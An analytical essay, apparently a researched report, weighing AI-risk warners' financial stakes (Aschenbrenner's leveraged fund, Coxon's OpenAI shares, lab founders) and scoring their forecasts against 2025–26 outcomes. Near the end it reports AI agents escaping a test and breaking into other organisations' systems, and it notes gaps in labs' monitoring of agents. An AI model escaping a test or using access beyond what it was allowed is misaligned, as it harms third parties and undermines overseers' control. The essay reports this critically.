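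The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* notes that the building boom Aschenbrenner predicted is happening. Similarly, Elon Musk agreed with him about what superintelligent AI could do but warned that the timing of investments "matters immensely", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*.

Debt also made the July prices a poor guide to what investors thought of AI, because some of them had to sell. In South Korea, private investors had borrowed a record 38 trillion won, about $26 billion, by June, much of it to buy the same memory companies. Brown (2026) points out in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* that many of them faced demands from their lenders in the same week as Aschenbrenner.

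Aaron Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, uses a formula published in 1956 by John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, to explain why the leverage was dangerous even if the forecast was right. Suppose a portfolio of AI shares earns 40 per cent a year more than cash on average, with a volatility (a measure of how widely returns swing) of 50 per cent. With L dollars of shares for every dollar of capital, the typical growth rate is 0.4L − 0.125L². The first term is the extra profit, and the second is the damage from large swings, which grows with the square of L.

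| Shares per $1 of capital | Typical growth per year, beyond cash |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | 32% |
| $1.60 | 38% |
| $3.20 | 0% |
| $3.50 | −12% |
| $4.00 | −33% |

Even with this extremely favourable forecast, an investor who holds more than $3.20 of shares for every dollar of capital will typically lose money. The $1.60 that Aschenbrenner reported for the start of July is the best amount in Brown's example, but it leaves out the fund's short positions. If the higher figures in the press are more accurate, the fund was likely to fail eventually, however well AI did.

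Brown's argument also makes the fund's successes weaker evidence. With the best level of leverage, his hypothetical portfolio would typically grow by 17 per cent in half a year, and a gain of 439 per cent would occur less than once in a century. He concludes that Aschenbrenner needed luck as well as insight. Admirers who blame leverage for the July loss should therefore also credit it with much of the earlier gain.

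Duncan had compared Aschenbrenner to Michael Burry, who foresaw the American mortgage crisis of 2008 and made a fortune betting on it. Brown, who has studied those bets, instead emphasizes that investors who foresaw the crisis paid for years to keep their positions open, and that Burry's own clients nearly forced him out before he was proved right.

The Anthropic stake comes closest to showing how the thesis would have done without borrowed money. Banks don't normally lend against private shares that are hard to sell, so they couldn't take the stake from him in July, and it went on to make a large profit. That was partly luck, because he had tried and failed to sell Anthropic shares during the crisis.

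Investors and engineers have challenged the link he draws between better AI and higher profits. According to Mint, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides said that link depends on the leading labs keeping their advantage over competitors. Adam Majmudar, an engineer at OpenAI, said the November letter is repeatedly wrong about what lets a company charge high prices. Either objection could be right even if superintelligence arrives on schedule.

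Aschenbrenner expects Anthropic and OpenAI to have combined annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in October 2026, and its quarterly growth had slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. A large shortfall would be better evidence against his forecast than the July losses, because a bank can't cause a revenue shortfall by calling in a loan.

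## Warners who kept shares, or left to join or found rival companies

Aschenbrenner bought shares that would rise if other investors accepted his forecast. Jacob Coxon owned shares in OpenAI and spent the autumn of 2026 asking governments to slow the company down. He kept the shares for two months after resigning from Anthropic, until ridicule changed his mind about keeping them. The shares would lose value if governments heeded his warning, so they are a poor explanation for why he gave it, but owning them made him easy to criticize.

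### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September, and by the next evening the post had more than 115 million views. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes it at length. To explain why people build something they fear, Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this reasoning a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should start on its own. He wanted the American labs to agree on a slower pace, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made easier, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable.

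The next day he told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He would have reached his vesting cliff in early November, less than two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. The listing made most of his former colleagues multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

Coxon's timing is good evidence that he was sincere. Kokotajlo had to choose between his equity and his freedom to criticise, but Coxon could have had both by waiting two months. An opportunist would have collected the shares and resigned in the week of the listing, when a warning would also have attracted much attention. Mills points out that researchers who resigned from other labs over safety, particularly Google, left after years of work, presumably with vested stock. However, Coxon may also have disliked the job, and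 outsiders can't say how much leaving early cost him without knowing the size of his grant.

According to the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon quit over what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", but he had spent most of that time at OpenAI. The worst Coxon himself told Mills about Anthropic's conduct so far was that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. He also admitted that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. This makes him more believable on other points, because a story about a skipped safety test would have served him better.

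By November, Coxon was making a harsher charge. Grayson (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that he said at Stanford University that the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" to stop worried employees from leaving. Coxon based this claim about executives' motives on the labs' financial incentives. It goes well beyond what he told Mills but doesn't contradict it.

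### The "blood money" exchange

Coxon made that remark to about 200 people at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI on 9 November. He was speaking with Rob Reich, a political philosopher who had recently joined the California governor's advisory group on AI. Reich asked why Coxon hadn't given up his OpenAI shares, and whether keeping them damaged his credibility.

"I like money, bro," Coxon answered. "I agree, it's blood money." According to NDTV, Coxon accepted that he could take the moral high ground by giving the shares away, and said he would do it if he thought a donation "would change anything". When Reich raised it again, Coxon suggested that Reich could stop asking. Reich called that a dodge, and Coxon agreed.

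Coxon said he wasn't sure that resigning had been right, because he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. He didn't rule out going back to a lab. NDTV notes that these doubts are about how best to reduce the danger and don't mean he had changed his mind about it. He also had not been polite about his former employers, even though he had a reason to be if he wanted his old job back.

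His embarrassing answer about money is some evidence that he was honest. Someone feigning alarm would probably have promised the shares to charity on the spot, winning applause without giving up anything that evening. But his reason for keeping them was weak. He told the same audience that people had to press governments to slow AI down. Political campaigns cost money, so a large donation might well have changed something.

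Reich found a real inconsistency. If the shares are blood money, Coxon shouldn't profit from them by his own standards. But this is a criticism of Coxon's conduct and doesn't show that his warning is wrong. A doctor who smokes can still be right about cigarettes, and her patients would learn more about the risk from cancer statistics than from her habits.

### How the shares could influence him

Coxon hasn't disclosed how much OpenAI equity he holds. At Stanford he proposed that no more than 5 per cent of AI computing power should go to training new models, with an international body monitoring the chips. If his equity is worth $2 million and such a rule would halve OpenAI's value, its adoption would cost him $1 million. If his campaigning makes governments one percentage point more likely to adopt it, campaigning costs him $10,000 on average.

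If the critics who call such warnings advertising are right, alarm could raise the share price instead, and a rise of half a per cent would earn him $10,000. Either sum is tiny compared with the $2 million in shares he owns, so the shares give him little reason to exaggerate or play down the danger. He also deserves only slight credit for speaking against his own stake, because he risked little money by doing so.

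Some readers might suspect Coxon's motives, because an OpenAI shareholder can benefit when Anthropic suffers. He attacked Anthropic ten weeks before its listing. On its first day of trading, he joined protesters outside its headquarters and said that "Anthropic should refuse to do RSI", according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), which carries an interview by the news agency AFP. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. If only Anthropic had refused, OpenAI might have pulled ahead.

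His other statements don't fit the theory that he was a shareholder trying to help OpenAI. In his resignation post, he accused both companies and said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes better than OpenAI's. He also said in the AFP interview that the two companies had no choice but to coordinate and slow down, Boursorama reports.

Coxon was quick to question other people's financial motives. He blamed President Trump's light regulation of AI partly on two advisers, David Sacks and Jensen Huang. Grayson reports him saying that they "only say things that benefit their stock price". Huang, a prominent sceptic of AI doom, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that labs use to train their models, so he does gain if governments leave the labs alone. Coxon's warnings mostly don't benefit him financially. Huang's financial interest is a good reason to discount his reassurances,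 but it doesn't make him wrong, and Coxon can't know that money is Huang's only motive.

Andrew Ho called the labs overvalued while he held OpenAI shares he could not sell, so his view is harder to dismiss in this way. Sceptics, too, can speak against their financial interest in shares they have kept.

### Coxon's pledge to donate

A few days after the Stanford event, Coxon reversed himself and told AFP that he had committed to giving all the proceeds of his shares to AI safety organisations, but he didn't say which ones. The sum could be large because investors had reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion that month. The Standard says the company plans to go public in 2027.

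He made the pledge after he refused in public and people mocked him for it, so he may have made it partly to repair his reputation. But giving up the shares would be an expensive way to do that. If they are worth $2 million and the mockery threatened to cost him $500,000 in future earnings, an insincere man would have kept them. The pledge would therefore be fairly strong evidence of sincerity if he had already paid.

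So far he has only made a promise. OpenAI shares are hard to sell, and outsiders may not be able to check for years whether he has kept his word. He could make the promise more convincing by naming the recipients or transferring the shares to a charity he doesn't control.

Even a completed donation wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. The organisations would receive more if OpenAI's value rose before Coxon sold. He also plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in AI safety, so some of the money could in principle go to his own employer. This second conflict is minor, because his salary would return at most part of what he gave away.

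### What colleagues confirmed

Coxon's shares matter least in judging his most famous claim, that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, because those people could confirm or deny it themselves. Hubinger confirmed it within minutes, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

Hubinger is one of the people Coxon was describing, and he has himself said what he believes, so the claim about him does not depend on Coxon's character or shares. Even if Coxon had invented the whole story to become famous, a sceptic would have to argue that Hubinger was lying too, and find a separate motive for him, since he still worked at Anthropic and had no resignation to justify.

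However, Hubinger confirmed only part of what Coxon had written, as a comparison of their statements shows:

| Coxon's claim | Hubinger's reply |
|---|---|
| AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | He puts the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, which runs to about 2036 |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Anthropic "is trying its best", but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one |
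| The labs are racing towards AI that improves itself | Self-improvement is happening faster than Anthropic expected, and the superintelligence it could produce is what worries him. He thinks present models pose little risk |

Hubinger supported Coxon's report of what people believe but not his judgment of how Anthropic behaves. Hubinger's time limit was also several years longer than Coxon's. Someone could agree with all of Hubinger's reply and still think Anthropic was right to continue.

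Other colleagues replied in agreement. Fortune reports two current Anthropic employees doing so, while Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, counts several current and former ones. We can't tell from these replies how common the belief is. If only 5 per cent of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees agreed with Coxon, about 265 people would, more than enough to produce a handful of public replies. Hubinger also leads a team that looks for ways Anthropic's safety work could fail, a job that probably attracts people who are already worried.

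There is some evidence from outside Anthropic. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that OpenAI leaders, including Altman, had said days earlier that AI was entering a scary, uncontrollable phase. Executives may have their own reasons for saying so, but anyone who claims that Coxon misrepresented the industry has to explain why people with such different jobs and employers said similar things in public.

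Grayson reports that Coxon also said at Stanford that people at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and some of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario had privately discussed whether the world would benefit from an Anthropic-led coup against the US government. Discussing whether a coup would be good is very different from planning one, and people who study extreme futures discuss many unpleasant possibilities. Unlike the claim that Hubinger confirmed, this one depends on Coxon's memory and fairness unless someone who took part confirms the conversation or explains its context.

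### Former staff who opposed OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to consider their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They included Kokotajlo, Hilton, Saunders and Wainwright, who had all signed the right-to-warn letter. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a more conventional company. The twelve argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that OpenAI's leaders had used this structure to attract staff.

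It is mostly unclear which of the twelve still held equity. Kokotajlo had confirmed eleven months earlier that he still had his units, but he may have sold them since. The restructuring was likely to benefit holders. It replaced OpenAI's profit participation units (PPUs), which had capped payouts, with ordinary equity, according to The National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026).

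Suppose a former employee's units could never pay more than $5 million, but the same share of the company would be worth $8 million as ordinary equity. By opposing the change to ordinary equity, he would be arguing against his own $3 million gain, so keeping his units would make his brief more credible. However, OpenAI hasn't disclosed the actual limits, and he would have much less to lose if his limit were too high to matter.

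Anyone who worked for a competitor, as Markov did at Anthropic, had different incentives. A ruling against OpenAI would also have helped Musk, who had founded a rival AI company. Neither fact bears much on whether the former employees described OpenAI's promises correctly, since a court could compare their account with recruitment messages and company documents.

The court never settled the question. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, and the following spring a jury found for Altman because Musk had sued too late. By then, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring. The campaign says the most important one requires the new company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. The concessions suggest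 that the former employees' concern was reasonable, though they don't establish that the original plan was unlawful.

### Researchers who joined a rival

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Later that month he joined Anthropic, which benefited when customers and researchers saw it as the safer company.

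Leaving to join or found a rival company is weak evidence that a warning was sincere, because the move didn't require a sacrifice. AI researchers change employers frequently, often for a great deal of money. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, report that the coding company Cursor was said to have attracted an intern with a $20 million package, and that two founders of the start-up Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI. A researcher who leaves for better pay can say that he left over safety, and few outsiders could tell whether that was true.

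A researcher who moves to a rival may own shares in both companies. Suppose he has $1 million in OpenAI equity and $3 million in Anthropic equity, and his criticism lowers OpenAI's value by 2 per cent and raises Anthropic's by 1 per cent. He would lose $20,000 on OpenAI and gain $30,000 on Anthropic, so he would profit overall even though his OpenAI stake might seem a reason to trust him. Coxon had no Anthropic shares when he spoke, so he had no such gain to offset a fall in OpenAI's value.

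Criticism of both employers is more convincing than criticism of the old one alone. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then accused both. A researcher who criticizes only OpenAI while working at Anthropic will probably be asked what he thinks of Anthropic, and his contract may stop him from answering freely. Leike's claim about computing power can be judged without knowing whether he also criticizes his new employer, because OpenAI's internal records could confirm or refute it.

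### Founders who left OpenAI

Daniela Amodei said in Stanford eCorner's *Helpful Honest Harmless AI* (2024) that she and six others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic together. The company presented itself from the start as the more safety-minded lab. At the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, it was worth about $1.3 trillion. A founder who owned 1 per cent of it would have held shares worth about $13 billion.

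That wealth is weak evidence of why they left. They founded Anthropic in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and can't have counted on it growing so large. They may have hoped to do well, as most founders do. But sceptics who use the 2026 share price to explain a 2021 decision make the same mistake as admirers who value Kokotajlo's sacrifice at a price OpenAI equity reached later.

The shares matter much more to what the founders say now. Anthropic justifies its existence by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful people should be among those who build it. A founder whose shares are worth billions of dollars has a strong financial motive to believe this. If he came to believe that nobody should build superintelligence, he would have to give up most of the plans that make his shares valuable. His warnings that AI is dangerous are therefore more credible than his claim that the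 danger makes his own company necessary.

Ilya Sutskever, a less clear case, left OpenAI in May 2024 and soon co-founded a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence. People often count him among those who left over safety, but when he resigned he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. The new company's name is better evidence of what he wanted to work on than of any objection to OpenAI. One of his co-founders, Daniel Gross, also an early backer of Aschenbrenner's fund, later left for Meta. Renbarger and Weber attribute the move to a "fat payday", though Gross may have had other reasons.

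Founders can still show that they believe their warnings by supporting rules that would hurt their own companies more than their competitors. Supporting a binding limit on training, especially one that took effect while their company was ahead, would be stronger evidence than a general call for caution, which costs them very little. If such a limit cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the founder with 1 per cent would lose $1.3 billion, and few people would campaign for that without believing in the danger.

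## How the warners' predictions have fared

Readers can now check several of Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's predictions without knowing what either man gave up or earned. Both predicted AI's abilities and the investment in it well, although events often happened later than they expected. They were less accurate about politics and society, and their most alarming forecasts are for dates that haven't arrived yet.

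### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He imagined 2022 in detail, then imagined 2023 as if his account of 2022 had come true, and continued this way to 2026. He expected events to depart from his story quickly. If critics later held this against him, he wanted to see an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021.

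| Prediction | Due | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models earn back their training costs within about a year | 2023 | Met | OpenAI was earning over $2 billion a year by December, and training had cost upwards of $100 million |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Missed | The shortage got worse, and none of the seven factories opened since 2022 could make the most advanced chips |
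| AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts | 2025 | Missed by three years | A system called Cicero did it in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
| AI assistants do valuable paid work | 2026 | Met | OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $105 billion a year by August |
| The internet splits into political territories with separate software | 2026 | Missed | Kokotajlo accepts that it didn't happen |

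In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories, and said he had "basically missed" on AI propaganda, though he still wasn't sure how much of it there was. In his best passage, he predicted that in 2025 bigger models would no longer be in fashion, and labs would instead make models work for longer before answering. This is a good description of the reasoning models and agents that labs were selling by then.

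In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a LessWrong user graded 35 predictions Kokotajlo had made for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 completely right. The yearly figures add up to nine partly right and seven wrong, although the printed totals are eight and six. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were completely right, compared with seven of the 16 for 2024. The grader thought Kokotajlo predicted technology better than its social effects.

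The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Some of the warmest praise comes from another colleague, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but then listed exceptions. For example, the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not in 2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted.

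Kokotajlo wrote the essay before he worked at OpenAI, by asking what people could do next with existing technology. Because his best forecasting didn't rely on inside access, it is evidence of good judgement about AI, but not evidence that lab staff can see what is coming. He told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. There is also a selection effect, because many people wrote about AI's future in 2021 and readers in 2026 mostly go back to the essays that did well.

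### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, describes how a fictional leading lab develops superintelligence. It contains more numbers than the 2021 essay, so it's easier to check.

| Prediction | Due | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | Mid-2025 | Missed | The best score was 74.5 per cent |
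| The leading lab is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | Missed by about four months | OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025 |
| It earns $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | Met | OpenAI was earning about $20 billion |
| It earns $55 billion a year | End of 2026 | Met | Anthropic was earning about $81 billion by the end of October |
| It is worth $2.5 trillion | End of 2026 | Not yet due, but far behind | Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion in November |
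| AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence | During 2027 | Not yet due | Nothing yet |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's early 2026 review of its own scenario, estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario's imaginary lab reached $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took six months, about a third of the pace. Revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario.

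The overall figure depends on how these results are averaged. Averaging by category gives between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of the 15 are about computing power, and the authors didn't want one topic to count for so much. They later changed their overall estimate to "more like 75%".

Two of the categories are also hard to score. One is the length of coding task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. It grew 1.04 times as fast as the authors' forecasting model implied for a scenario like theirs, but only 0.66 times as fast as a graph they had shared, which contained an error, showed. The other is how much AI speeds up the labs' own software research. One author explained to a reviewer at Second Thoughts that the score there is low mostly because the authors changed their minds about how large the effect had been to begin with.

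The authors have an obvious interest in scoring well, but they published their calculations and reported several misses. Their predictions also look reasonable compared with other people's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasters that they helped run. Respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 per cent. They also expected the leading labs' revenue to be only about half of what it was. *AI 2027* also overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, but its revenue forecast was much more accurate.

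If progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected the growth of computing power and staff to slow, so they shifted this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By then Kokotajlo's own median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, so both already thought the scenario's date of 2027 was probably too early.

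### Aschenbrenner's forecasts

Some of the dates in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) are approximate, and he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" without giving a probability.

| Prediction | Due | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces many college graduates | 2025–26 | Met on standard tests | No single score settles it |
| One big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI | Mid-2026 | Missed | Anthropic was reportedly earning $65 billion in July |
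| Open models, which anyone can download, fall far behind the best private ones | About mid-2026 | Missed | They were roughly three to six months behind |
| The world invests about $500 billion in AI | 2026 | Not yet due, apparently on track | The total for the full year |
| AGI arrives | 2027 | Not yet due | Nothing yet |
| The US government starts its own AGI project | 2027–28 | Not yet due | Nothing yet |

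The verdict on open models comes from *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which a member of the Effective Altruism Forum published in June. It marks three of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, including the one on capital spending, as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as still open and two as too early to judge. It also lists in advance the evidence that would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria later.

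Aschenbrenner's prediction about open models was hard to prove wrong. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicted that a few American labs would be way ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets". If open models fell behind, he would be right about the labs' lead, and if they kept up, he could say that the secrets had leaked, so the forecast deserves little credit either way. No lab got far ahead of the others, even in America. *AI 2027* placed its leading lab three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors later put the real gap at two months at most.

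In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. This is to be expected, since data centres take years to build and companies announce them in advance, while a government takeover of AI research depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

### The $100 billion revenue forecast

In March 2026, another review on the Effective Altruism Forum called his revenue prediction his clearest miss. The AI model Claude did most of the analysis, and its highest revenue estimate was $60 billion. The review came too early to judge a prediction for mid-2026, but by summer its conclusion was correct.

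The most reliable recent figure is the $81 billion for October, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) attributes to Anthropic's stock-market filing. The $65 billion for July came from an unnamed source, as did Axios's September report that OpenAI was earning nearly $70 billion a year. That report is hard to reconcile with PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), which put the figure at about $50 billion a few weeks later. All of these figures are below $100 billion.

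Anthropic's total is also overstated relative to OpenAI's because, when customers buy access through a cloud company, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only its own share (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).

Aschenbrenner was thinking of an established giant such as Google or Microsoft, but he took his growth rate from OpenAI. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he noted that OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. He rounded his projection for early 2025 up to $10 billion and arrived at $100 billion by mid-2026. Without the rounding, the trend reaches $64 billion in August 2026 and $100 billion in December. OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $40 billion in August, below the trend, while Anthropic's was almost exactly on it.

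Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 per cent in the third quarter. At that rate it would pass $100 billion a year shortly before the end of December. It may not get there so soon, because *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) also reports a warning in the filing that growth could slow sharply. I think he made a bigger error in expecting open models to fade, since they kept up, whereas his two-year revenue forecast was out by only about six months.

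### Claims about OpenAI's conduct

Both men also made claims about how OpenAI behaved. Those claims were already true or false when the men made them, so later events can only provide more evidence.

Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo said OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. A hacker stole secrets from the company that year, and OpenAI didn't tell the FBI at the time, according to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*. OpenAI said it had dealt with the breach and told its board before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, the theft shows that the company had been vulnerable, but not that it still was when he wrote the memo.

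He went further in the essay, predicting that American labs would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. Outsiders can't check this prediction, because successful spies don't disclose what they have taken. China's progress doesn't settle it either, because Chinese companies could have caught up by stealing secrets, training their models on the answers of American ones, or doing good research.

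In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into another company's systems. Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about people getting into labs' systems, but he also wrote that labs would feel stupid if a rogue superintelligence escaped because nobody had tested it on computers cut off from the internet. He deserves a little credit for that warning, but he didn't predict that ordinary agents would break into a software company in 2026, and the attack doesn't show that spies could have stolen from OpenAI.

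Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly. The attack alone is weak evidence that he was right, because the problem wasn't unique to OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported that month that Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The third-hand account of executives dismissing two employees' warnings about monitoring is more relevant, because he had complained that safety procedures rarely slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI later announced "universal monitoring for risky actions" in its agents, including during tests, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Lieu's office. This suggests that its earlier monitoring had gaps and that it was willing to close them.

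His August 2024 statement that nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left is much easier to check, because the company's staff records could confirm or refute it and it doesn't depend on how people interpret a word like "responsibly".

Vague warnings tend to seem confirmed whatever happens next. Suppose ten kinds of incident would each seem to confirm that a lab is careless, and each has a 20 per cent chance of happening within two years even at a careful lab. If the incidents are independent, a careful lab has an 89 per cent chance of at least one, so seeing one should raise the odds that the lab is careless by no more than about 12 per cent. If the warner had named in advance one event that had only a 5 per cent chance of happening at a careful lab, seeing it could raise the odds as much as twentyfold.

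### Comparing the man who risked money with the man who made it

Comparing Kokotajlo, who risked his equity, with Aschenbrenner, who built a fund, is too little evidence to tell whether warners who lost money forecast better than those who profited. Even if money had nothing to do with accuracy, the warner who lost money would be more accurate in half of such pairs. Luck would become an unlikely explanation if that warner were more accurate in all five of five pairs, which would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

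The two men also don't fit neatly into these groups, because Kokotajlo got his units back and Aschenbrenner turned down close to a million dollars. They answered different questions, and Aschenbrenner was writing ten months earlier. Kokotajlo and his colleagues were right that a lab would earn $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Aschenbrenner would have been right too if he had chosen the same number. The count of hits and misses in the tables mostly depends on which predictions went into them.

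The returns of Aschenbrenner's fund are a poor measure of how accurate his forecast was, because borrowing and timing made them swing sharply while the forecast stayed the same. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

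Neither man gave probabilities for most of his dated predictions, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for those predictions. Kokotajlo did give a 50 per cent chance in 2024 of AGI by 2027, which will score 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by then.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Kokotajlo also put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. He gave no date, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence against his estimate, and if one happened, there might be nobody left to check it. If he had spread the 70 per cent evenly over 20 years, the chance of getting from June 2024 to December 2026 without a catastrophe would be about 91 per cent. For a forecaster who spread 10 per cent over the same 20 years, it would be about 99 per cent.

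A good record of predicting revenue and coding test results supports the view that AI will become very capable soon, which is one step in the argument for catastrophe. It provides almost no evidence about whether people will be able to control such systems, since someone could have predicted every number in *AI 2027* correctly and still been quite wrong about that.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his 2021 essay should increase her trust in his later forecasts. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. The essay had covered the progression from text predictors to chatbots to agents. *AI 2027* covers a shorter period but predicts more change, including large organisations of AI agents, models that keep learning as they work, and AI that speeds up AI research. He thought it was probably harder to get right.
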